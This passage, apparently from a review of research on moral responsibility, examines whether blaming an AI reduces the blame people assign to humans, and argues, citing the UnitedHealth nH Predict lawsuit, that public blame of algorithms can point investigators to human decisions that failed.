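These experiments measured cheating, not blame, and did not compare the words "tool" and "agent". Together with Carro and Lagnado's results, however, they suggest that people have an incentive to give an AI vague goals, because vagueness may make it easier to ask for something dishonest and others may then blame them less. A company that designs an interface around such goals has some responsibility for this, because it could require users to be more explicit.

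### Does blaming the machine excuse a person?

People can blame a machine without reducing the blame they assign to a person. In most of these studies, participants rated each party separately, so they could give every party the maximum blame.

To find out whether an AI takes blame away from a doctor, researchers could ask one group how much they blame a doctor who followed wrong advice from a printed chart, and another how much they blame a doctor and an AI when the doctor followed the AI's wrong advice. Suppose the first group gives the doctor 70 points out of 100. If the second group gives the AI 40 and the doctor 70, the AI's blame is additional. If it gives the doctor only 45, the AI has probably reduced the doctor's blame by 25 points. But if the second group has to divide 100 points between the doctor and the AI, any points they give the AI leave fewer for the doctor, so the researchers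 can't tell whether the AI really reduced the doctor's blame.

The evidence is mixed on whether people hold humans less responsible when they hold an AI more responsible. In the warning-system study, participants held the driver somewhat less responsible when they held the AI more so. But in an earlier study of 127 people by Epstein and colleagues, those who saw more of a human-like mind in the AI rated its responsibility at 4.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.03 among the rest. They also held the technologist and the crowd more responsible, and the artist no less responsible. This is only a correlation, because the researchers had not varied how they described the AI.

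Using an AI can even increase the blame a person receives. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* describes an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. British participants blamed people more for harmful content produced with a language model than for harmful content produced without one.

The reasons people give are also a useful check on whom they blame. For example, a patient might say that the program caused her overdose and that the hospital should have tested it. She would be blaming the program without excusing the hospital.

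### Scapegoat or warning sign?

Many scholars have treated blaming computers as scapegoating, one of the barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum identified. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible and that companies can hide behind one. But they argue that when the public blames an AI, investigators should treat the complaint as evidence of where something went wrong, rather than dismiss it.

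The content of a complaint can indicate what went wrong. People who say they do not know how a system works may be pointing to poor transparency. People who say that it overruled them, or that they could not change its decision, suggest that an organisation has given it too much authority. People who say that a system should never have been allowed to do something are objecting to a breach of moral or safety standards, which may involve several parties.

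Their main example is a lawsuit that families of deceased patients brought in 2023 against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict wrongly denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company kept using it despite knowing it had a 90 percent error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says the program was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

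A relative who says "the algorithm refused her care" may be wrong about who formally made the decision. But the complaint gives an investigator a reason to ask how often reviewers departed from the program's recommendations, and what happened to those who did. The answers would help test UnitedHealth's description of the program as a guide.

This suggests that blaming the computer is scapegoating if the inquiry stops there and the people who chose, tested or relied on the machine never have to explain themselves. It is informative if it helps people find a human decision that could have been different, and the person or company that made it. A bank clerk who blames the computer usually wants to end the conversation, while a customer who blames it usually wants somebody to look into the problem.

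Killoran and Park make an argument but report no experiment, and they do not show that each kind of complaint reliably matches the failure they assign to it. Few people know how the software they use works, so their confusion about a system may reveal little about why it failed. Complaints also come only from people who know a machine was involved. A job applicant whom a program rejects overnight may never find out that a program made the decision, so an employer cannot take a lack of complaints as evidence that its software is fair.
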